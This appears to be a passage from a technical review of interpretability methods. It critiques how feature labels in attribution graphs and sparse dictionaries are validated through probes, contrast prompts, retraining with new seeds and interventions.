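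| Concept | Examples with the concept | Examples without it | Layer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | toxic sentences | the same sentences rewritten politely | 22 | 90.0% |
| Sentiment | positive film reviews | negative film reviews | 21 | 80.1% |
| Reasoning | questions that need several facts | questions that need one fact | 15 | 87.6% |
| Truthfulness | true statements | false statements | 14 | 88.2% |

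The table gives the layer where the average score of the positive examples rises most steeply. Palit and colleagues used 100 prompts for each concept and built a graph for each prompt at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, about 10,400 graphs in all.

Interventions show that probe graphs contain features that affect the score but are missing from ordinary graphs. For toxicity, removing the features found only in the probe graph lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the ordinary graph changed the next token every time but lowered the score only to 101.8.

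However, these interventions test effects on the probe score, which may not measure the concept. If the two groups of examples also differ in length, vocabulary or type of question, the probe can pick up that difference. The graph will then correctly trace the features behind the score, but researchers will mislabel them.

### Three tempting labels

In the notation of Palit and colleagues, L11/F9661 is feature 9661 in layer 11.

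| Feature | Where it recurs | Tempting label | Better label | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0/F4345 | 87 of 100 sentiment cases | sentiment | the style of film reviews | almost equal activation on positive and negative reviews |
| L11/F9661 | 71 reasoning graphs, no memorisation graphs | reasoning | a comparison of two options | active on phrases such as "formal or casual" |
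| L9/F2578 | 14 to 21 of 100 truthfulness prompts | a false statement | a place name | active on names of cities, countries and regions |

The sentiment feature was the most informative feature in a regression that predicted each prompt's probe score from the features present. This ranking deserves limited weight because the feature was missing from only 13 prompts, so its coefficient depends on how those 13 differ from the rest. The regression also predicted sentiment poorly, explaining at most 23% of the variance at any layer and 8% at layer 21.

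The better label is still uncertain. Every sentiment prompt is a film review, so the count of 87 fits "film reviews", "opinionated writing" or anything else the reviews share. The same feature is also one of the two most informative for toxicity. It is present in about half of the toxicity prompts, and Palit and colleagues label it there as responding to expletives and slurs. It's unlikely that 87% of film reviews contain slurs, so unless one of the feature numbers is a misprint, the two datasets have led to incompatible labels for one feature, much as they did for neuron 221.

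For reasoning, the confusion likely comes from HotpotQA, the dataset that supplied the multi-step questions. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built it by asking crowd workers to write questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. By design, about a quarter were comparisons, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" The memorisation prompts came from a different dataset, TriviaQA. The count of 71 against zero is therefore strong evidence that the feature separates the two datasets, but the datasets differ in more than the number of reasoning steps.

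The numbers don't fit the comparison label perfectly either. If a quarter of the 100 questions were comparisons, there would be 25, but the feature appears in 71 graphs. The sample may have contained unusually many comparisons, or the feature may respond to something broader. An appendix also attributes the same behaviour to a different feature, L0/F3969. One useful test would be a question that needs two steps but no comparison, such as Palit and colleagues' example, "The director of Spirited Away also directed which earlier film featuring a young witch?"

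Palit and colleagues call the place-name feature a falsehood detector and suggest that it is sensitive to geographic mismatches, such as Berlin being the capital of France. The source of their city statements makes this doubtful. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) gives each city one true and one false statement, and draws false countries in proportion to how often they occur in the true statements. The mere presence of a place name therefore gives almost no information about whether a city statement is true.

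A place-name feature could still predict the probe score, because the truthfulness prompts mix city statements with other factual claims and with Spanish-English translations. Suppose city statements average a score of 30 and translations average 50, whether they are true or false. The feature would then predict a lower score without responding to falsehood. Comparing its activation on true and false statements about each city would show whether it also responds to falsehood.

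Another truthfulness feature, L1/F3007, appears in 49 of 100 prompts. The same paper gives it three different descriptions: proper names and academic institutions, a neutral encyclopedic style, and French names and text. Its recurrence can't show which description is right.

### Six to 21 times as often as a random feature

Palit and colleagues argue that the graphs for a concept share a core set of features but differ outside it. They measured how often each concept's top predictive features appeared across the 100 graphs, at the layer in the table above and at the layer where the probe was most accurate. These features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Toxicity and sentiment had the strongest and most stable results, while the figure for reasoning was lower.

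This is reasonable evidence that the graphs reuse features across prompts, but it doesn't show that the shared features represent the concept. The sentiment feature that appears in 87 of 100 cases would help produce a high ratio, even though it barely distinguishes praise from criticism.

What the ratio means also depends on where the random features come from, which the paper hardly specifies. A toxicity graph has about 356 features. If the dictionary had a million features, a random one would be in such a graph about 0.04% of the time, and a feature in 5 of 100 graphs would be about 140 times as common. The reported ratios are so much lower that the baseline probably comes from a narrower group, perhaps features that appear in at least one graph. But a random feature from that group might be tied to a single film's subject, and any feature of film reviews in general would then appear in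 many more graphs.

The method of choosing the top features favors common ones as well. The candidates were already among the most active features on the same prompts. Palit and colleagues then used ridge regression, which shrinks every coefficient towards zero. For a feature present in a share p of n prompts and uncorrelated with the others, the fraction of its apparent effect that survives is

np(1 − p) / (np(1 − p) + α)

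where α, the strength of the shrinkage, was 10. With 100 prompts, a feature in one graph keeps 9% of its apparent effect and a feature in fifty keeps 71%. Even if someone shuffled the probe scores at random, the features with the largest coefficients would tend to be more common than average.

A better baseline would therefore be to run the same selection on shuffled scores. Another would be to use ordinary features of the same kind of text, matched for how often they are active. It would also help to select the features on film reviews and count them on other text, such as restaurant reviews or private letters. More film reviews would add little, because a hundred prompts from one source have a small effective sample size.

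### Different circuits for the same task

Palit and colleagues present their shared core as a more nuanced picture than the one in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, where Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that a task has no single circuit. Chen and colleagues studied connections between GPT-2's attention heads and MLP layers, without a dictionary. In their main task, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

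They searched for small sets of connections that could do the task with all others switched off, and penalised overlap with sets they had already found. Two such sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time and shared only 96 connections. Over 20 searches with the penalty, 11 connections appeared in every set, or 0.15% of all those used. Without the penalty, 20 connections appeared in every set, or 0.30%.

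The shared connections matter more than these percentages suggest. Each set contains about 3% of the model's connections, so 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them. The 11 shared connections also reached over 90% accuracy by themselves, and three of them alone reached 86.7%.

The apparent importance of the three-connection core depended on how Chen and colleagues grouped the prompts, which came in two templates that differ in the order of the names. When they used both templates together, removing the core from the circuits already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. When they searched on each template separately, they found small, accurate circuits that avoided all three connections, so only a circuit that had to handle both templates needed the core.

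This result doesn't contradict the shared core in the probe graphs, but those graphs don't replicate the result. Chen and colleagues kept the task fixed and looked for different sets of connections that were each sufficient for it, while Palit and colleagues applied one procedure to different prompts and recorded which features contributed. A model could use two sufficient circuits at once, and an attribution graph could include features from both.

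Differences between circuits can mislead too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of words, varying only how common the words were. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common words, but they worked about as well on words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest of the five models, a core shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues didn't test dictionary features, but if the same holds for these features, a feature's absence from some graphs could reflect the choice of words rather than a different mechanism.

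### Contrast prompts

To find out whether a feature responds to the concept or the format, researchers can change one and keep the other. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) tested language models in a similar way in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, making small edits to test examples that usually changed the correct answer. In one film review, they changed a complaint that the film fails to connect with its audience into praise for the deep connection it creates. Models did up to 25% worse on the edited examples than on the originals, which suggests that they had partly relied on other regularities in the data.

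For the sentiment feature, a set of four prompts can vary both sentiment and format. The table gives the predictions of four labels.

| Prompt | "Positive sentiment" | "Film review" | "Praise in a film review" | "Opinionated writing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This film was a joy from start to finish. | active | active | active | active |
| This film was a bore from start to finish. | inactive | active | inactive | active |
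| My first week at work was a joy from start to finish. | active | inactive | inactive | active |
| My first week at work was a bore from start to finish. | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |

The existing data cover only the first two rows. They count against "positive sentiment" and "praise in a film review", but distinguishing "film review" from "opinionated writing" requires data from the last two rows. If the feature is active on all four prompts, running a neutral sentence such as "My first week at work ends on Friday" would check whether it is active on everything.

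Suppose the activations are 10, 9.6, 1.2 and 1.0. Changing the sentiment changes the activation by 0.3 on average, and changing the format changes it by 8.7, so "film review" is the best of the four labels. Looking at all four values is safer than relying on the averages, because a feature with activations of 10, 0, 0 and 0 has an average change of 5 for both sentiment and format but responds only to one combination of the two.

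One set could also give misleading results because of a particular word, such as "joy", so researchers need many sets with different wording. The activation signatures described earlier don't solve this problem, because their probe prompts keep both the concepts and the sentence structure close to the original. To test a feature's role as well as its activity, researchers would also need a graph for each prompt and a probe trained on both formats, since a probe trained only on film reviews might give meaningless scores for sentences about work.

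Contrast prompts control only for the confounds that researchers think of. The toxicity examples were already paired by meaning, and Palit and colleagues expected the pairs to isolate the intent to harm. But making a sentence polite usually removes its swear words, and the two most informative features respond to insults and slurs. A better set would include a slur quoted in a neutral report and a threat in polite language.

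Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied both kinds of contrast on a large scale. They looked for SAE features that were more active on worked reasoning than on ordinary web text, and took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Then they inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text that involved no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, though some of these increases were small. In the main models, 23% to 66% of the features had a large increase.

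For 248 of the features that passed, a language model also wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. None of the 248 kept the label "reasoning". Non-reasoning text counted as a false alarm only if it produced more than half the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted as a miss only if it produced less than a twentieth of that maximum.

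But the language model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and many reasonable labels might fail such an extensive search. Running the same search on features with well-supported labels, such as the one for adding 6 and 9, would show how much a failure should count. Passing wouldn't prove a label right either, because no one can write every relevant variation, as Gardner and colleagues note about their own contrast sets.

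## When the dictionary produces the recurrence

Contrast prompts can expose a label that describes the format of a text instead of the concept under study. They are much less likely to expose a mistake in the dictionary, because researchers usually use the same dictionary for every graph of a model. If the dictionary misdescribes how the model works, the mistake can recur across prompts as reliably as a correct finding would.

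Several known mistakes come from the pressure for sparsity. Training rewards a dictionary for reconstructing the model's activations with few active features, but not for following the model's own steps.

### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can turn a calculation with several steps into a single step. A toy network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) shows how. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

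e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a is true and b is false, e is 1. If c is true and d is false, g is 1. When both hold, the second layer gives i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. When only one XOR is true, i = 1 − 1 = 0. The network therefore needs both layers to reach its answer.

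A faithful dictionary would have one feature for each neuron. But first-layer features in a CLT can also write to the second layer's output, so the CLT can act as a lookup table instead. For example, the feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is active on only one of the 16 possible inputs and can write the correct values of e, g and i all at once. Twelve features like this, one for each input that activates any neuron, reproduce both layers perfectly.

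| Inputs | Number of inputs | Active features, one per neuron | Active features, lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both XORs true | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One XOR true | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither true | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all 16 | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The lookup table is sparser, so training favours it even though it omits the second step. A CLT trained on this network learned this kind of shortcut and reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features.

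The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use also accounts for how strongly a feature writes to each layer, but it still favours shortcuts. It depends on the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2. If four separate features each wrote one of those vectors, their lengths would add up to 4.

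All four graphs for inputs where both XORs are true would wrongly show the answer coming straight from the first layer. Setting e to zero in the real network changes the answer to 0, but the lookup table still predicts 1.

This is harder to show in a language model, where nobody knows the true steps. The best published example is the Copenhagen prompt described earlier. In its per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this, and its average path from input to output is 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues say the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the model really does reinforce these features across layers, but the per-layer graph could also be wrong.

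Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found indirect evidence in two open-source CLTs. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They call this result preliminary, and a feature could be real without resembling one neuron. Still, a label such as "Copenhagen" is better supported as a description of when a CLT feature is active than as part of a claim about how many steps the model takes.

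### Circles that become lookup tables

The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in models' representations of numbers includes a circle on which numbers with the same last digit share a position. Each digit is 36° further round than the one before, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding these angles gives 540°, which is the same position as 180°, the angle for 5, and 5 is the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15.

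A sparse dictionary has to cover such a circle with separate features. Suppose one feature points towards the digit 6. Its activation is the cosine of the angle between the current digit and 6, minus a threshold, and the feature is active when the result is positive.

| Threshold | Digits that activate the feature | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | "6" |
| 0.7 | 5, 6, 7 | "close to 6" |
| 0.2 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | "middle to high digits" |

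The model is the same in every row. All three labels correctly describe the feature's activity and would do so on any number of prompts, but none of them reveals the circle. In their review of circuit research, Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in this way, because their training preserves information but not geometry, and give the lookup features for addition as an example.

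Newer evidence suggests that a dictionary can keep more of the structure than this implies. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three open-source transcoders for counterparts of the 28 addition neurons Feucht and colleagues had found. Most of the features that wrote to the same part of the layer's output closely matched individual neurons and had similar repeating patterns. Removing these features' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

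The transcoders also contained addition features that matched the neurons less closely and had weaker effects. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider these features artifacts of training. Both they and the closely matching features could recur across graphs of sums, so recurrence alone wouldn't distinguish them. The transcoders were per-layer, so it is unclear how well the cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku preserves that model's arithmetic.

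### Labels with hidden exceptions

Dictionaries often split a general concept into several narrower features, which is probably why no single feature was active on all twelve "during" prompts. Ameisen and colleagues add that features seem to become less general as the dictionary grows. A feature's recurrence can therefore fall just because the dictionary is larger.

In a related problem called absorption, a general feature stays inactive wherever a narrower one already covers the same information. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose the model represents "lion" as the sum of two directions, one shared by all words that start with L and one specific to lions. If the "lion" feature includes both directions, the L feature stays inactive on "lion"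 but still activates on a rarer word such as "lute", which has no separate feature in the dictionary.

| Dictionary | Word | "Starts with L" | "Lion" | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | lute | active | inactive | 1 |
| Without absorption | lion | active | active | 2 |
| With absorption | lute | active | inactive | 1 |
| With absorption | lion | inactive | active | 1 |

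With absorption, the "lion" feature writes both directions, so the reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active feature. The general feature can stay inactive on "lion" if its encoder subtracts the lion direction, because its input is then 1 − 1 = 0 on "lion" but still 1 on "lute".

A general feature for words that start with L might be active on eighteen of twenty test words but miss "lion" and "London" in every sentence that contains them. From those twenty words alone, a researcher might accept the label and dismiss the two misses as noise. Common words are probably the most likely to have their own features, so the exceptions may include the first examples anyone would think of. To detect absorption, researchers can check whether the misses always involve the same words and whether another feature produces the missing effects on them.

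It isn't clear how common absorption is in the transcoders used for attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues list it as a limitation and say it can produce, for example, a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in SAEs trained on MLP outputs, though they suspect the standard test doesn't suit such SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski write that neither splitting nor absorption appears in their transcoders by default.

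In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, features that closely matched a neuron were typically active only about a third as often as the neuron. Even without absorption, a feature can be inactive in many contexts where the model uses the neuron it matches.

### Training the dictionary again

SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If the features were already in the model, changing the seed should make little difference to which ones an SAE finds. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds, then matched features between them. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

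Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. The share of one SAE's features that appeared in no other SAE fell slowly as more were trained, and was still about 35% with nine SAEs for the Pythia model. SAEs trained with an older sparsity penalty shared more features.

A feature that disappears on retraining can still have a convincing label. Paulo and Belrose describe such a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when the feature was active, but the feature's best match in the SAE trained with the other seed had a similarity of only 0.10. The feature might recur in every such citation, yet a researcher who used the other seed might never have seen it.

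In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, perhaps partly because these SAEs had only 16,384 features.

Removing the stable features also hurt the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for the unstable features being active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

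Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different seeds span much the same set of directions, even when no individual features match, so they aren't just noise. The digit circle illustrates how this could happen. One run might divide it into arcs centred on whole digits, and another into arcs centred halfway between them. Both sets of features would cover the same circle but need different labels.

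Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on transcoders, which are closer to what researchers use for attribution graphs. They trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features in one transcoder that had a close match in the other.

| Features in the dictionary | Found again with another seed | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations | Share of those found again that match a neuron |
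|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% | 67% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% | 48% |

The larger dictionaries had a greater number of reproducible features, but these made up a much smaller share of the total. In the largest dictionary, only about one activation in seven came from a feature with a match in the other run. If these results carry over to the dictionaries behind published graphs, many of the features researchers have labelled would not reappear after retraining.

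### Good labels for a random network

Good label scores don't show that the dictionary has found something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on models with random weights. In many settings, automatic labels for these SAEs scored about as well as labels for SAEs of trained models. The result held across a wide range of Pythia model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights.

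One likely reason is that even a random network's activations depend on the words in its input. A dictionary could therefore learn a feature that is active on the word "Texas". A "Texas" label would be accurate, and the feature would recur wherever the word appeared, even though the network had learned nothing about Texas.

This affects the activation part of a label more than the effect part. A random network has not learned to connect Dallas with Austin, so a consistent path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" would be much harder to explain as an accident of the input words. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline, along with measures of how abstract a feature is. For recurrence, the equivalent baseline would be how often a random network's best-labelled features reappear on the same prompts.

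### How much a second dictionary adds

Researchers can answer some of these worries by checking whether a feature recurs in other dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. A feature at the 95% threshold has about a 90% chance of appearing in both of two new dictionaries, compared with 0.25% for a feature at the 5% threshold. Two retrained dictionaries are therefore enough to separate these groups fairly well.

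The new dictionaries have to start from different weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs to shared initial weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest how this can happen. With one of their training methods, features that didn't match a neuron often stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Two dictionaries with the same starting weights could therefore agree on such features without having learned them from the model.

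Changing the seed doesn't remove biases that come from the training method. Ten CLTs trained with ten seeds would all be optimized for the same objective, which favors the same shortcuts. Reappearance also doesn't show which of two labels is correct, since a feature that responds to film reviews could reappear under every seed and still be mislabeled as a sentiment feature. To test for shared biases, researchers need to compare the dictionary with a different method, preferably on a task where they already know something about the mechanism.

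*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes such a comparison. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a year later than 1711. Earlier researchers had traced this ability to neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire trained a CLT for the same model, picked influential features from a graph of the 1711 prompt, and tested them on prompts with about 100 starting years.

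The CLT did find features that promote larger numbers, without the targeted experiments that the earlier work had needed. But several of its features behaved quite differently from the neurons.

| Feature | Starting years where it has an effect | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | little dependence on the starting year | years above 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | years from about 10 to 30 |
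| 349410 | 11 only | years around 11 |
| 399423 | odd years | even numbers |

Counting how often a feature recurs would be misleading here. Feature 425104 would recur across starting years, but it doesn't compare anything, and it promotes 62 even when the war starts in 1790. Feature 461858 is closer to a comparison but would be active for only nine starting years. Goodfire suspects that similar narrow features exist for other years, so the label "greater than" may fit the group of features better than any one of them.

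The even-number feature has no obvious use in this task. In ordinary text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposites in general, so "even numbers" would be too narrow a label. Goodfire selected all the features from one prompt, and selecting them across many might have produced a cleaner match with the neurons.

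### The Texas circuit in raw neurons

Another way to avoid a dictionary's distortions is not to use one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits directly through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. On a subject-verb agreement test, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. With a suitable attribution method, the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features.

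They also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the model and found 257 neurons with high attribution. From these, they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Anthropic's researchers had found with a CLT in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

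This is good evidence that the intermediate step isn't an artifact of the CLT. It is weaker evidence for the exact set of groups, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and selected less than a tenth of the neurons by hand. The result also comes from a different model, so it supports a claim about how language models answer such questions, not about any particular feature in Haiku's dictionary.

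The individual neurons fit their group names only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'". Both names make sense on the Dallas prompt but would be poor general labels.

Shabalin and Piotrowski connect the two approaches by showing that, in the later layers of many of the models they tested, over half of transcoder activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron. These features also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the real layer on how small changes to the input affect the output. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone scored about the same, while the remaining features alone scored about 0.05.

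A matching neuron is a useful sign that a feature reflects the model's computation, but a feature without one may still reflect it. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron was in almost none. They aren't sure whether the model uses these phrase features.

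### Which parts of a label carry over

The broad role of a group of features seems to carry over best. The "Texas" step appears with CLT features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with per-layer transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B and with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The exact boundaries of a label are less secure, because they can change with the dictionary's size, seed and sparsity. The claim that a single feature has the role by itself is also less secure.

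Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M with several seeds, then measured how well the connections in one seed's graph could be reconstructed from another's. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than an empty graph. Pairing each feature with at most one counterpart scored 0.22. Replacing each feature with a weighted mix of features from the other SAE raised the score to 0.57.

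The mixes scored higher, at 0.85, on the part of the graph that involves only features active on the text. But these mixes could include inactive features from the other SAE, which an ordinary attribution graph leaves out. Without those, the score fell to 0.47. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features that came closest to the cutoff for being active recovered 73% of the loss. These are small SAEs in a very small model, so the exact numbers may not apply to larger transcoders.

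If a "Texas" feature seems to be missing from a second dictionary's graph, researchers should check whether it only just missed the cutoff and whether several features now share its role. For example, if the second dictionary has separate features for Texan cities, politics and sport, and together they are active on the same prompts and raise the same outputs as the original feature, "Texas" is still a reasonable label for the group. At least one comparison should use per-layer transcoders or neurons to check that the model really uses Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, because a second CLT could take the same shortcut as the first.

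## How an intervention tests a label, and how the test misleads

A second dictionary can show that a feature isn't an accident of training, but not what the feature does in the model. To test that, researchers change the feature's activation in the real model and check whether later features and the output change as expected from the label.

### Changing a feature step by step

Hanna and colleagues give a simple example in Gemma-2-2B. Their graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas had a group of "Texas" features, and their graph for the same question about Oakland had a group for California. They suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas question and added the California ones.

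| Step | Choice or result |
|---|---|
| Choose the features | the "Texas" group, at the word "Dallas", and the "California" group |
| Choose the strength | "Texas" multiplied by −4, "California" set to 10 times its original value |
| Choose the layers | 16 to 21, late enough for all the changed features to have an effect |
| Compare the output | "Austin" falls from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" becomes the top answer at 30% |

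To write the change into the model, researchers add this to the MLP output of each chosen layer:

(new activation − original activation) × the feature's decoder vector for that layer

If a feature's activation is 4, setting it to zero (ablation) subtracts four times its decoder vector. Multiplying the activation by −4 instead gives −16, which subtracts 20 times the vector, a change five times as large. No text would produce an activation of −16, because real activations are never negative.

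A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to several layers, so an intervention on it can count the same effect twice. If researchers add the feature's contribution at layer 2, the MLP at layer 3 may already respond to it, and adding the layer-3 contribution would then duplicate that response. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let only the layers after the range respond. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range. This captures knock-on effects there, but errors can build up because the method repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. The library from Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained patching.

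With constrained patching, the choice of layer range can hide an effect. In one acronym prompt, features for the word "Analytics" affect the answer "DAG" mostly through "say A" features in layer 13 and beyond. If the range covers those layers, their MLP outputs can't change and most of the effect disappears. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect. That is reasonable when looking for a mechanism, but it makes the effect look larger than it would with a range chosen in advance. To test a label on new prompts, researchers should keep the range and strength they chose earlier.

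Researchers also have to decide whether attention patterns can change during an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues freeze them, as they do when building the graph, so the intervention tests the effects shown in the graph. The entity swaps in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) let attention change, which comes closer to testing what the model would do if the feature really had a different value. If running both versions shows that a feature matters only when attention can change, the feature probably works by changing where the model attends.

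### Three kinds of inconsistency

Suppose a researcher suppresses a "Texas" feature on a new prompt, "The capital of the state containing Houston is", where the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 80%. If the label is correct, "Austin" should become less likely and the capitals of other states more likely.

| Result after suppressing the feature | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "Austin" falls to 30%, and other state capitals rise | consistent |
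| "Austin" stays at about 80% | no effect |
| "Austin" rises to 95% | opposite effect |
| "Austin" falls to 30%, and words such as "the" and "not" rise | different effect |

A researcher who records only the probability of "Austin" can easily miss the last result. The feature also has to be active on the prompt, since suppressing an inactive feature tests nothing. The researcher needs to decide beforehand how small a change counts as no effect.

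Some predictions can hardly fail an intervention test. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on a later feature depends on the same weights that produced the edge in the graph. If the patched range ends at the later feature's layer, the result is guaranteed to agree with the graph. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises "Austin". Suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, so the graph is tested mainly by whether C and "Austin" fall too.

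### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well such knock-on effects match the graph by ablating every feature on 20 prompts and recording how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

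The Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier comes from a similar test of effects on later features. Each ablation covered three layers, starting with the layer where the feature reads its input. Few pairs of features had high influence but no real effect, or the reverse.

This test ignores sign, so it can't detect opposite effects, one of the three kinds of inconsistency. It probably also includes some direct effects that were almost certain to agree.

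Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check, comparing the whole local replacement model with the original. They made the same change at one token position in both models, with attention frozen, and compared how the activations in later layers shifted. The changes included random directions, features' encoder vectors and the effects of altering an earlier feature. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared difference of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

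Over later layers, the predicted direction of the shift became gradually less accurate, and its predicted size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Predictions about a feature's effect a few layers later are therefore much more reliable than predictions about its effect on a distant output. If intervening on an early "Dallas" feature doesn't change the answer as expected, the graph may be wrong even though the label is right.

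The figures 0.72 and 0.8 both come from comparing a graph or replacement model with the original model. The calculations would be the same if every feature had the wrong label, so neither figure is a success rate for labels.

### How a correct label can fail

An intervention may be too weak to show a real effect. When Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the activation of a "say A" feature in the acronym prompt by −1, the answer barely changed, but it did change when they multiplied by −5. The "say A" supernode contained only one feature, while "say D" contained six, and "say A" affected the answer through another group. The researchers suspect that interventions often capture only part of a mechanism, which would explain why such large changes are needed.

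Other features may also carry the same information. If two features can each keep "Austin" as the top answer, ablating either one alone won't change the answer, but ablating both would. *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that ablating one of several overlapping features can lead to underestimating the role of the group. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that a group of features had a role that didn't show up when they were changed one at a time, because the unchanged features compensated.

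In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) separate two questions that a single ablation mixes up. Installation copies a feature's value from a prompt that shows a behaviour into a similar prompt that doesn't, which tests whether the value is enough to produce the behaviour. Removal copies the value the other way, which tests whether the behaviour depends on it. They express each result as a share of the natural difference between the two prompts.

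Che and Li tried this with a direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that separates familiar from unfamiliar entities, such as films and basketball players. The model declined to answer, or said it didn't know, about 45 percentage points more often for unfamiliar entities. Installing the direction reproduced 89% of this difference, but removing it eliminated only 7%. A researcher who tested only removal might conclude that the direction doesn't matter. Che and Li suggest that later parts of the model may compensate for its loss, but the model might ordinarily rely on something else instead.

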